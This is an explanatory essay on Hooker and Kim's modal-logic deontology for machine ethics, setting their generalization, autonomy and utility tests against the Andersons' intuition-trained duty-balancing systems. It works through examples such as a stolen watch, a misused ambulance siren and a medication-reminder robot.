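# Hooker and Kim's modal-logic deontology for machine ethics

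## Machine ethics built on moral intuition, and the case against it

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines whose own decisions meet ethical standards. In 2018 John Hooker, a professor of business ethics and operations research at Carnegie Mellon University, and Tae Wan Kim, an ethicist at its business school, proposed a way to judge the rules that such machines follow. They aim to do this without moral intuitions, which are judgements that an act is right or wrong that do not come from an argument. They treat each rule as a set of reasons joined to an act (if these reasons apply, do this) and ask whether an agent could coherently act on those reasons. To answer this, they test each rule for generalization, respect for autonomy and utility, and they state the tests in modal logic.

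Hooker and Kim developed the proposal over three papers, the last written with Thomas Donaldson, a business ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim 2018) presented the tests at the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim 2019), published in AI Magazine, put the argument in ordinary prose and drew the bolder conclusion that a machine acting on coherent reasons of its own could not act unethically. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson 2021), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, combined the tests with machine learning, which supplies the facts.

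All three papers work within deontology, which judges acts by duties and the agent's reasons, not by results alone. Its central figure, Immanuel Kant, examined the maxim of an act, the policy on which a person acts. His Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will as a law for everyone. Borrowing money on a promise one does not mean to keep fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would lend on a promise. The Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kim and colleagues trace their generalization test to the Formula of Universal Law and their autonomy test to the Formula of Humanity, but note that their formulations differ from Kant's.

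### How to read the symbols

Modal logic adds two operators to ordinary logic: □, usually read as "necessarily", and ◇, usually read as "possibly". Logicians who study knowledge and belief read □S, where S is a statement, as "the agent knows S" or "the agent believes S". Hooker and Kim instead use □S to mean that the agent is rationally constrained to believe S, so that denying it would be irrational. They define ◇S as ¬□¬S, where ¬ means "not", so ◇S means that the agent can rationally believe S.

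Let S be "it will rain in Pittsburgh a year from today". A sensible person could believe or deny this, so ◇S and ◇¬S both hold and □S does not. If S is instead "2 + 2 = 4", then □S holds, even for a child who sincerely answers 5. On the usual belief reading, where □S means that the person believes S, it would be false for that child.

Another symbol, P, is used for physical possibility, so P(S) means that S could be true in the physical world. The tests rely on the combination ◇P(S), which means that the agent can rationally believe S to be physically possible. If the agent has good but misleading evidence, ◇P(S) can be true even when P(S) is false. Kim and colleagues borrow the notation to make their statements more exact, but they define no deductive system and offer no formal semantics. Someone therefore has to judge separately what it would be irrational to deny.

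### The Andersons' system

Hooker and Kim argue against the work of Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whom they credit with having done more than anyone to develop machine ethics. Michael Anderson is a computer scientist who taught at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe starting with a program called Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an act, Jeremy multiplied a pleasure score (from −2 to 2) by a likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It added the products for each act and chose the act with the highest total. The researchers moved on because this kind of calculation can justify killing one person to save five.

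Anderson and Anderson turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross listed seven: fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and self-improvement. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), the Andersons explain that the list appealed to them partly because it combines duties about consequences with duties about justice and rights. But Ross offered no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties beyond the intuitions of thoughtful, well-educated people. The Andersons thought this left too much room for excuses, since anyone could call the duty that suited them the weightiest. They wanted a decision rule and proposed to learn it from ethicists' verdicts.

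Anderson and colleagues tested their approach on a medical dilemma in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The three relevant duties are non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Each case is then described by three differences, one for each duty, found by subtracting the worse option's scores from the better option's. Only 18 such cases can arise for this dilemma, and the researchers trained their program, MedEthEx, on four of them. The program learned by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The researchers made the negative examples by swapping the two options.

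| Patient refuses | Ethicists' verdict | Differences (non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy) | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) | autonomy ≥ 3 |
| A drug to ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | (0, −2, 2) | non-maleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1 |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months, in denial of the cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) | non-maleficence ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ −2 |
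| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | Try again | (0, 4, −2) | beneficence ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ −2 |

One option is preferable to another if its differences meet every bound in at least one row. This means a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The four clauses also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases.

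The Andersons then put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and programmed it to remind patients to take their medicine (Anderson and Anderson, 2010, *Robot Be Good*). A doctor enters how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause, and how quickly. The duty scores change as the hours pass, and the robot emails an overseer once the principle favours doing so.

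Hooker and Kim concentrate on one scenario of this type. A doctor has prescribed a medicine for a particular time, and taking it then would make the patient a little more comfortable. The patient, when reminded, does not want it. Should the system notify the overseer? The Andersons take the right answer to be no, on the authority of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. In the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy, Hooker and Kim set out the scores as follows:

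- Notify: (0, 1, −2)
- Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

The differences in favour of not notifying are (0, −2, 4). The autonomy difference of 4 meets the bound of 3 in the table's top row, so the learned principle favours not notifying. The differences in favour of notifying are (0, 2, −4), which satisfy no row. Hooker and Kim reject this verdict, arguing that notifying the overseer does not interfere with anything the patient plans to do.

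### Can ethicists' intuitions bear the weight?

The principle can be no better than the verdicts it is based on. In a passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons appeal to an "expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" and doubt that ordinary people are the best judges of dilemmas. Hooker and Kim reply that moral intuitions vary with morally irrelevant situational cues, and that professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from anyone else's. They add that engineers want self-driving cars largely because human error causes accidents, so it would be odd to reintroduce it through the cars' ethics.

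Hooker and Kim's 2018 evidence about professional ethicists was thin, as they partly admit. They cite a review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, but concede in a footnote that it covers whether ethicists behave as they say people should, not studies of ethicists' intuitions. They connect the two by supposing that people often let intuition guide their behaviour. But an ethicist may recognise what is right and fail to do it, so poor conduct is weak evidence of poor judgement.

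The case against relying on moral intuition was stronger by 2021, when Kim and colleagues cited several studies of philosophers' judgements, including two by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman. In 2012 they gave professional philosophers and comparison groups the same hypothetical cases in different orders, and the order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar effects from order and wording, and neither a forced pause for reflection nor self-reported expertise on the issue reduced them.

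This weakens the claim that training makes moral judgement stable. It is less of a problem for the Andersons' system, because they train it only on cases where ethicists agree, and the classic order effects appear in puzzles on which people are torn. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a later program that derives principles from a dialogue with an ethicist in any chosen domain. The Andersons put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, about 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time; without that person the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Sixty percent of the questions came from the training cases. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refusal of treatment, the dilemma with which this line of research began. Agreement is only indirect evidence that the program is right, since a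 bias that ethicists share would also produce it.

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may be unable to abstain, because doing nothing is also a choice. They add that the Andersons themselves hoped machine ethics would help with dilemmas that ethicists cannot resolve. The Andersons' policy is sensible for the kind of machine Anderson and colleagues had in mind, an adviser that hands hard cases back to a person, but a car at speed has nobody to hand them to.

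Critics of the appeal to experts can still rely on intuition. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, doubts that anyone can say what makes someone an expert in ethics, given how much reasonable people differ about the good. Misselhorn proposes interviewing people in care about what they value, then letting the robot learn how each user weighs autonomy against health or privacy. Hooker and Kim would object to relying on those intuitions as well.

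### The falsely accused manager

Hooker and Kim also object to scoring autonomy as a quantity. They imagine a company whose manager is unjustly accused of fraud. The company can send her to prison by testifying falsely against her, which would satisfy the media and raise its share price, benefiting ten thousand people. If each beneficiary adds one point of beneficence, the total is 10,000, and the system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to condemn the plan. With a single shareholder, −2 would presumably be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

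The argument depends on the system adding up scores. Jeremy did this, so the example works against it. The principle in the table instead checks each duty against a separate lower bound, and a weighted sum could not replace it. Anderson and Anderson report having proved this, and two of the training cases are enough to show why. Let n, b and a be positive weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3a > 4n + 4b, while trying again with the chemotherapy requires n + b > a. Then a would have to be both larger than four-thirds of n + b and smaller than n + b, which is impossible.

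The number of people affected also counts differently from how Hooker and Kim suppose. Anderson and colleagues combine it with the intensity and duration of the effect into a single level for each duty, and on their original scale that level stops at 2. Suppose framing the manager scores −2 on autonomy and +2 on beneficence, and leaving her alone scores the reverse. The autonomy difference of 4 decides in favour of leaving her alone, whether the company has one shareholder or ten thousand.

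Hooker and Kim's arithmetic is wrong, but their complaint that the system has no adequate notion of autonomy still stands. Suppose an ethicist scored the two options only 2 points apart on autonomy, and 4 apart on both harm and benefit. Framing her would then satisfy the bottom row of the table (beneficence ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ −2), while leaving her alone would satisfy the row above it (non-maleficence ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ −2), so the principle would rank each option above the other. The Andersons never meant clauses learned from patient cases to govern corporate fraud, and they would train a new principle on new cases. But the result would then depend on whether the gap in autonomy is 2 or 4, and the only basis for that number is the ethicist's intuition. In GenEth the scale can also change. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts stand, the program requires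 a new feature or a wider range of scores.

### Intuition as one input

The Andersons do not need intuitions to be infallible, because they modelled their procedure on the political philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. One starts with confident verdicts about cases, frames a principle that fits them, tests it on further cases, and revises the verdicts or the principle until the two agree. On this view, an order effect is a reason to distrust a particular verdict. Hooker and Kim grant that intuition may be an important part of ethical reasoning in this sense, and insist only that an intuition is not an argument. Kim and colleagues go further, arguing that designers need independent principles to judge whether the training data are any good, so extracting the principles from the data would be viciously circular.

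A follower of Rawls can reply that the circle is harmless as long as either the principle or the intuitions can be revised. In practice, the Andersons nearly always revise the principle. Their Philosophy Now article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes the goal as a principle that agrees with intuition, and when a new case conflicts with what MedEthEx has learned, they refine the clauses to match the ethicists' judgments. GenEth exposes contradictory verdicts, and an ethicist could then withdraw one, but the learning algorithm cannot overrule a verdict the ethicist keeps.

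## Action plans and the generalization test

Hooker and Kim start from what it is to act, whereas the Andersons start from ethicists' verdicts. Chemistry and biology completely explain a mosquito's bite, and nobody supposes that the mosquito thought about its hunger first. A person's hiccup is likewise mere behaviour. But if the person holds their breath to stop the hiccups, there are two explanations. One is in terms of nerves and muscles. The other is that the person had often heard that this works, found the hiccups annoying and thought it worth a try. In the December 2018 draft of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, which bears only his name, Hooker defines an action as behaviour that has both kinds of explanation. The agent's reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain the behaviour.

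Philosophers call this a dual standpoint theory. Kant thought people belong both to the natural order of cause and effect and to a "noumenal" world of thought, but he also described the noumenal world as only a standpoint that reason must take to see itself as acting. Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard later developed less metaphysical versions. The theory suits Hooker and Kim because it allows actions to have physical causes. On a rival view, an action is free if the agent's reasoning caused it, but that reasoning has physical causes too, and a brain scan can show a decision a few seconds before the person is aware of making it. Neither fact is a problem for the dual standpoint theory, as long as the reasons also explain the behaviour.

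The philosopher Dana Nelkin objected in 2000 that such theories do not settle whether people are free. Hooker replies in the same draft that his version avoids the problem well enough for ethics, which needs only a way to tell actions from mere behaviour. He accepts that agents may then not be responsible for their actions, if responsibility means that they could have chosen otherwise. His position seems fair, since none of the three tests involves that kind of freedom.

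### From one agent's reasons to everyone's

A person who acts for reasons has in effect accepted the conditional "if these reasons apply, do this." Hooker and Kim call this conditional an action plan and write it C(a) ⇒ A(a), where a is the agent, C(a) is the list of reasons and A(a) is the act. The arrow means that the agent takes the reasons to justify the act, not that they cause it or logically imply it. The reasons must be jointly sufficient, meaning that the agent has decided to act whenever they all apply. Each reason must also be necessary, meaning that the agent might not act without it.

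Moral particularists would resist this step. They deny that moral judgement depends on general principles, partly because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may be irrelevant or count against it in another. A thief who steals whenever it is safe might stop if the shopkeeper were an old friend, and no list of reasons can anticipate every such case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, if particularism is true, "there is not much room for moral principles". Kim and colleagues answer in a footnote that particularists grant that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory need not treat every case alike. The objection is more serious for people than for rule-based machines, because programmers have to end a machine's list of reasons somewhere.

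The next step is the universality of reason, the premise that the validity of reasoning does not depend on who is doing it. If certain reasons justify an act for one agent, they justify it for any agent to whom they apply. In the 2018 essay *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, Hooker calls this a working hypothesis that all of science shares and says that ethics needs nothing more.

Hooker and Kim's generalization principle requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Suppose someone lies simply because it is convenient to deceive another person. If everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer deceive anyone. Hooker and Kim argue that the liar's policy therefore contradicts itself, because adopting it means adopting it for everyone, which would defeat its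 purpose. Their argument does not depend on predicting that one lie will lead to others.

In science, universality means that evidence that supports a conclusion for one researcher supports it for every researcher. Applied to lying, it means that anyone in the liar's position would be equally justified in lying. A liar can accept that and still hope that few people do lie, much as a chess player can see the opponent's best move and hope the opponent misses it. To reach a contradiction, Hooker and Kim need the stronger claim that choosing an act for oneself means choosing it for all agents. They assert this and refer readers to the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill for the argument. Kim and colleagues say outright that they do not try to defend their choice of principles. An egoist who does not accept the stronger claim has not obviously made a mistake in logic.

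Hooker and Kim also conclude that someone whose reasons fail the test is not acting at all. In his essay, Hooker compares such behaviour to a twitch or the buzzing of a bee. That is hard to believe of a thief, whose reasons would explain the theft to a detective even though they fail as a policy for everyone.

### The stolen watch

Kim and colleagues write the test as follows:

◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

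In words, agent a can rationally believe that it is physically possible for everyone to have this action plan while a's reasons still apply and a performs the act. Here ∀x means "for every agent x" and ∧ means "and". Without the clauses C(a) and A(a), a thief could say that the rule "steal whenever you can get away with it" works for everyone, because if everyone adopted it, cabinets would be locked and the rule would never apply.

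In 2018 Hooker and Kim said that a plan is generalizable *only if* the formula is true. In 2021 Kim and colleagues changed this to *if and only if*. The change rules out a plan that satisfies the formula but fails to generalize for some other reason. In both papers, a generalizable plan must still pass the autonomy and utility tests.

Their main example is a theft. A customer walks into a department store and sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras. The customer steals one, and the action plan is C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ A₁(a), where:

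- C₁(a): a would like to have a new watch.
- C₂(a): a can get away with stealing one.
- A₁(a): a will now steal the watch.

To apply the test, put these into the formula:

◇P(∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a))

Many other customers would like a watch and could take one as easily. If they all took one, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system, and C₂(a) would become false. The thief cannot rationally believe that everyone could act on the plan while C₂(a) stays true, so the formula is false and the theft is unethical. Kim and colleagues add that one could check the factual part by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

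The symbol P causes a difficulty that they do not discuss. No law of physics prevents a shopkeeper from leaving watches in an open case while customers carry them off, so the theft passes the test if "physically possible" is read literally. Kim and colleagues read P this loosely elsewhere. In one of their driving examples, a driver may brake hard for a pedestrian because it is possible that the car behind will avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable". For the theft to fail, P has to mean something stricter, such as "possible given how people would be likely to respond". A human reader switches between these meanings without noticing, but a programmer would have to choose one.

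### The ambulance driver

An ambulance driver is late for an appointment with the boss, and uses the siren and lights to get through traffic although there is no medical emergency. The reasons appear to be:

- C₄: I am late for an appointment with my boss.
- C₅: Traffic is so bad that only the siren and lights will get me there on time.
- C₆: I can get away with using them when there is no emergency.

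This plan would pass the generalization test. Ambulance drivers are seldom late for their bosses in heavy traffic, so all of them could do the same and still get away with it.

Hooker and Kim answer that these are probably not the driver's real reasons. Suppose that on another day the engine is slow to start and the driver is running late to collect the children from day care. If the driver would use the siren then too, the boss and the traffic are incidental. The real reasons are that being on time is important, the driver will be late without the siren, and the driver can get away with using it. If every ambulance driver acted on those reasons, the city would crack down and monitor its drivers, and C₆ would no longer hold.

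Hooker and Kim therefore require an action plan to be maximal, meaning as general as possible while still truly describing the agent's reasoning. Formally, let C and D be lists of reasons. If C ⇒ A is an action plan, and D implies C but C does not imply D, then D ⇒ A is not an action plan. Here D is the narrow list that includes the boss, and C is the broader one. Kim and colleagues likewise restate the theft as a plan to steal "an item on display in a shop", because the thief's justification does not depend on the item being a watch.

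Kim and colleagues also simplify the ambulance example to fit a self-driving vehicle, with the software's designer as the agent. The only remaining reason to use the siren and lights is that the ambulance would arrive sooner. If ambulances used them on every trip, other drivers would learn to ignore them, and they would no longer save time. A rule that also requires a medical emergency would pass the generalization test, since other drivers already give way to ambulances that follow it. An ambulance could therefore rush the same patient to hospital in the same way under either rule, though only the second rule is ethical.

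### Who decides what the real reasons are?

Maximality stops the driver from escaping the test by adding details to the action plan. But the condition only excludes narrower versions of the driver's plan after someone has identified that plan, because the formula cannot determine which plan is the driver's.

Hooker and Kim identify the relevant description of an action by changing the circumstances and asking whether the agent would still act. This question concerns the agent's psychology rather than right and wrong, so to that extent they avoid moral intuition. O'Neill takes a similar view in *Acting on Principle*, where the relevant description is the one in the agent's own maxim. In later work, O'Neill treats a maxim as the underlying principle that guides a person's more specific intentions, and accepts that people can be mistaken about their own maxims.

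The problem is that the psychological question may have no answer, for instance if the driver has never thought about day care. The answer may also be awkward, because if the driver is so afraid of this one boss that no other appointment would justify using the siren, the narrow plan is already maximal and passes the generalization test.

Barbara Herman, another Kantian, argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* that people need some moral knowledge before they can frame a maxim. This knowledge consists of what Herman calls "rules of moral salience," which people learn as they grow up and use to recognize the features of a situation that call for justification, such as the fact that an act would injure or deceive someone. Kant's test cannot supply these rules, because people rely on them in deciding what to test. If Herman is right, a driver who thinks only about punctuality may leave out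 important facts, such as that a siren forces everyone else to give way.

Hooker and Kim do not need all of this knowledge, because their formula includes the act as well as the reasons. A thief who never thinks about getting caught still fails the test, because if everyone with the same reasons stole, the watches would be under glass and the thief could not take one. Including the act does not resolve the case of the frightened driver.

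The problem is worse when the rule is in a machine. Suppose a programmer writes the narrow rule about bosses and heavy traffic into an ambulance's software. The code contains nothing more general, and it would pass the generalization test. In their 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so the plan to test is the programmer's reason for writing the rule, which someone has to find out separately. They concede that humans must identify the maximal plans, but describe this as judgement "only in matters of fact". That description is defensible if the programmer is honest and has thought about other cases.

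### Harmless plans that fail

Suppose a person who likes to look at paintings in peace knows that the local museum is empty at nine on Tuesday mornings, and goes then. If everyone with these reasons did the same, the museum would be crowded at that time and the reasons would no longer apply. The plan fails the generalization test exactly as the theft does, though hardly anyone would call the visit wrong. Herman discusses a similar case, in which someone plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the neighbours are in church and the courts are free.

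In *The Generalization Principle*, a chapter of Hooker's book *Taking Ethics Seriously* (2018), an ethical action is one with a coherent rationale. The museum visitor's rationale seems coherent, so perhaps the fault lies in how the plan is worded. Hooker gives this kind of reply to a more famous case. When the police came looking for Anne Frank and her family in Amsterdam, the people hiding them lied that they did not know where the family was. If everyone lied in such circumstances, the police would presumably stop believing the lies, so the principle seems to forbid this one. Hooker answers that the purpose of the lie is to conceal where the family is. The police learn nothing from an answer they disbelieve, so the lie would still serve its purpose if everyone told it.

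This works only for one description of the purpose. Police who disbelieve an answer can search the building. If the helpers lied to make the police go away, they needed the police to believe them, and the plan fails the test. Both descriptions are plausible, and the helpers may well have had both purposes. Anyone who already knows which verdict is right will be tempted to pick the description that produces it.

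Rewording the plan does not help the museum visitor, because quiet is the only reason for going at nine. The plan might pass the generalization test in a town where few people want a quiet museum, since the principle covers only people who share the visitor's reasons. But it would be strange if the same visit were wrong in Paris and acceptable in a small town.

A more promising repair is to ask only whether the act would still be possible if everyone did it. This would allow visiting a museum, which is possible even when it is crowded, and rule out stealing a watch, which is hard once watches are kept in locked cabinets. But some of Hooker's own examples of unethical acts would then pass the test. He argues that if every student with the usual reasons for cheating in an exam did so, either the school would crack down or grades would become meaningless. If grades became meaningless, students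 could still cheat but would gain nothing from it. Likewise, a person can still tell a convenient lie when nobody believes it.

Hooker could instead accept that the museum visit is wrong. He urges people to stick with their principles "even when we don't like the outcome", and a critic who rejects the verdict as absurd is relying on a moral intuition. But Hooker did not argue this way about Anne Frank, where he defends the principle by showing that it permits what most people think was right. If common moral opinion counts for the principle in that case, it should also count against it in the museum case.

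### Selfish plans that pass

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, raises the opposite problem. Suppose an agent plans never to help someone in need when helping would be a nuisance. If everyone followed this plan, there would still be people in need, helping would still be a nuisance, and the agent could still walk on, so the formula is true and the plan passes the generalization test.

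Kant agreed that such a world is possible but objected that nobody could rationally will to live in it, since everyone will sometimes need help. Using O'Neill's terms, McDonald says a plan has a conceptual inconsistency if it could not work if everyone adopted it, as with the watch, and a volitional inconsistency if it could work but no rational agent could will it. Hooker and Kim's formula detects only conceptual inconsistencies. The 2018 wording would have let them add a condition about what an agent can will, but "if and only if" rules that out unless they change the formula.

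The utility test fills much of this gap. It requires an agent to choose, from the acts that pass the other tests, one that it can rationally believe produces at least as much total utility as any alternative. Someone who could save a stranger from serious harm in a few minutes but walks on will normally fail this test. Hooker and Kim argue for the test by saying that a person who values happiness for its own sake must value anyone's happiness, because reason is universal. This is close to Kant's argument about helping.

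McDonald is right about the generalization test, but the example does not defeat all three tests together. The utility test still produces a duty to help, though it differs from Kant's. Kant thought that people must take others' needs seriously but may largely choose when and how to help. The utility test requires an agent to help whenever helping is the best option available, which McDonald finds too demanding.

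McDonald also draws on an older criticism by the philosopher Thomas Powers. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Powers warned that a simple consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, and he considered adding "buttressing" rules. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), the article McDonald relies on, compares three ways a machine might apply Kant's test: checking for mere consistency, using commonsense practical reasoning, and using a logic like the one that governs how people revise their beliefs.

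According to McDonald, Kant himself needed extra principles. To show that suicide out of self-love is wrong, he assumed that the purpose of self-love is to further life. But principles like this have exceptions, and even Kant might have allowed a suicide that saves loved ones. A machine that used them would need non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion that earlier facts supported. In ordinary deductive logic, a valid conclusion still follows no matter how many premises are added. McDonald doubts that programmers can put such principles into computable form and points out that Hooker and Kim do not supply any.

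Hooker and Kim do not need Kant's assumption about self-love. They test plans against facts about the world, which avoids the emptiness that Powers feared. The plan to steal a watch fails the test because shops would lock up their watches, not because the plan contradicts itself. But those facts have exceptions too. Shops usually respond to theft with better security, though a shop that is closing for good tomorrow may not. A machine applying the test would therefore still need non-monotonic reasoning to work out what would happen if everyone followed the plan.

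## The tests for autonomy and utility

An action plan can pass the generalization test and still interfere with another agent's action plan, so Hooker and Kim add a test of respect for autonomy. Such interference violates autonomy, and it usually happens through coercion, disabling injury, damage to someone's ability to reason, or death. Going against a mere preference does not violate autonomy. If a man wants his neighbour to paint a fence green and the neighbour paints it red, the neighbour has not interfered with anything the man is doing.

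Stopping a bicycle thief does not violate the thief's autonomy, because Hooker and Kim do not count unethical behaviour such as theft as action. But the coercion must prevent only the unethical behaviour. In their AI Magazine article, Hooker and Kim let a robot grab the arm of someone stealing a phone, but not lock a tax evader in a closet, because that would also prevent innocent acts. Hooker's 2018 draft makes an exception for implied consent. A householder may tie up a burglar if it would be irrational to doubt that the burglar would do the same in the householder's place. Oddly, this gives more protection to a burglar who would never tie anyone up.

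The argument for the principle starts from the universality of reason, which holds that reasons that justify an act for one agent justify it for all. If one person violates another's autonomy for certain reasons, the victim could conceivably have the same reasons to violate the first person's autonomy. The violator therefore endorses a violation of their own autonomy, which Kim and colleagues describe as "deciding not to do what I decide to do".

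The contradiction is hard to find. A bidder at an auction accepts that a rival with the same reasons may outbid them, but this means accepting defeat in some other circumstances, not deciding to lose now. Hooker and Kim (2018) argue instead that rules for agents in general are rational only if they are compatible, so a plan that interferes with other people's plans is irrational. That argument seems to make outbidding someone as irrational as assaulting them.

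### One victim or many

Kim and colleagues give a test for two agents. Agent a's plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) is consistent with agent b's plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b) when:

◇P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

Here ∨ means "or", so the formula is true if either half is true. The first half is true if a can rationally believe that both acts could happen. The second is true if a can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never hold together, in which case the acts would never conflict.

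This test would allow someone to throw a bomb into a crowd. Suppose a hundred people all plan to walk home, and the bomber expects to kill a few of them. The bomber can rationally believe that any given person will survive, so the bombing passes the test for each person, even though the bomber cannot rationally believe that all hundred will walk home.

Hooker and Kim's 2018 paper handles this case with a joint autonomy principle. A plan violates the joint autonomy of a set of other agents, a₁, a₂ and so on, when:

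□P(C(a) ∧ ⋀Cᵢ(aᵢ)) ∧ □(A(a) ↪ ¬⋀Aᵢ(aᵢ))

The symbol ⋀ joins the statements about all the other agents with "and", and ↪ means "interferes". In words, a must believe that everyone's reasons could hold at once, and that a's act would stop the others from all carrying out their plans. This formula defines a violation, whereas the 2021 formula defines consistency.

The sign ↪ represents interference in one direction only. Pulling someone off the street interferes with their crossing it, but their crossing does not interfere with the pulling. Hooker and Kim do not analyse interference any further. The 2021 formula drops the sign and tests only whether both acts could happen, so it cannot show who is interfering with whom. In a footnote, Kim and colleagues call the joint principle more adequate and add that the other agents' plans must be compatible with one another. Otherwise an agent might be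 blamed for a clash that two other agents had already created.

### Pulling a pedestrian off the street

A pedestrian wants to catch a bus on the other side of the street and plans to cross if no cars are coming. Someone who drags the pedestrian back when the street is empty violates their autonomy, because the reasons for crossing and the reasons for dragging can hold at the same time, but the pedestrian cannot cross while being pulled back.

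Now suppose a car is coming and the pedestrian has not noticed it. The rescuer's reasons include "a car is coming", while the pedestrian's include "no car is coming". These cannot both be true, and the pedestrian never planned to cross in front of a car, so the rescue passes the test even though it is just as forcible.

The verdict depends on the pedestrian's actual plan. A teenager who runs in front of cars for a dare plans to cross when one is coming, so pulling the teenager back interferes with that plan. The interference is permissible only if the dare is unethical, which it may well be, since it endangers the driver. A rescuer has no time to find out the plan, but under the box operator, the rescue is a violation only if it would be irrational to doubt that it interferes with the plan. Such doubt is rational because most people who step in front of a car have not seen it.

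### The medication reminder again

When a patient refuses a medicine that brings a little comfort, the Andersons' system scored notifying the overseer as a violation of autonomy and favoured keeping quiet. Hooker and Kim disagree. The patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but that preference is not an action plan. The patient may also plan not to tell the overseer personally, but the machine's message does not interfere with that plan. Hooker and Kim looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a reason to call notification a violation and found only expert opinion. They then assume that both options are generalizable and that notifying has the higher expected utility, because the medicine does some good, and conclude that the machine should notify the overseer.

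Hooker and Kim are right that the Andersons needed an argument, but the distinction between preferences and plans is a poor guide to privacy. Suppose the patient plans to tell the overseer on Sunday, after talking to her daughter. The machine's message defeats that plan. Her interest in privacy is hardly greater than that of a patient who only hopes nobody finds out, yet only she gets protection. The assumption about utility is also doubtful, since the message makes nobody more comfortable unless the overseer changes the patient's mind, perhaps by wearing her down.

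Hooker and Kim then change the case so that a reported refusal costs the patient some privileges. Notification can now interfere with a real plan, namely to use those privileges. They compare a policy of notifying only with the patient's prior informed consent and a policy of notifying regardless:

| Policy | Patient plans to use the privileges after taking the medicine | Patient plans to use them after refusing it, without having consented |
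|---|---|---|
| Notify after a refusal, if the patient consented | No violation: the patient cannot have both taken and refused it | No violation: the patient cannot have both consented and not consented |
| Notify after any refusal | No violation, for the same reason | Violation: both sets of reasons can hold |

Consent works by changing the patient's plans. In the AI Magazine article, someone who planned to travel next month and then agrees to surgery now plans to travel if there are no complications. The 2018 paper adds that staff must make sure the patient understands the consequences, perhaps by discussing them instead of handing over a pile of forms. The patient must also have realistic alternatives to consenting.

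But neither formula contains dates. Suppose a patient consents on admission and objects six months later. Hooker and Kim hold that any rational plan to use the privileges after a refusal must include the condition that the patient has not consented, so this patient has no plan that needs protecting. Patients can ordinarily withdraw consent to treatment, and a designer would have to add that to the formulas.

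### Braking with a car close behind

Kim and colleagues also apply the two-agent test to a driver. A pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows closely. Braking could cause a rear-end crash, but failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. An earlier version of their paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), says that this is not a trolley problem because braking might not cause an accident, whereas in a trolley problem someone is harmed whatever the agent does.

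Braking passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time. Not braking fails, since the driver cannot believe that the pedestrian could still carry out their plans. The driver must therefore brake, and Kim and colleagues see no need to check the other two principles.

The problem is that the formula checks only whether harmless braking is possible, however unlikely. Suppose the vehicle behind is a minibus carrying eight people, and braking has a 90 percent chance of causing a crash that kills them all. Braking would then cause 7.2 expected deaths, compared with one if the driver does not brake. Braking still passes and not braking still fails. The utility test cannot change this result because it is used to choose only among acts that pass the other tests.

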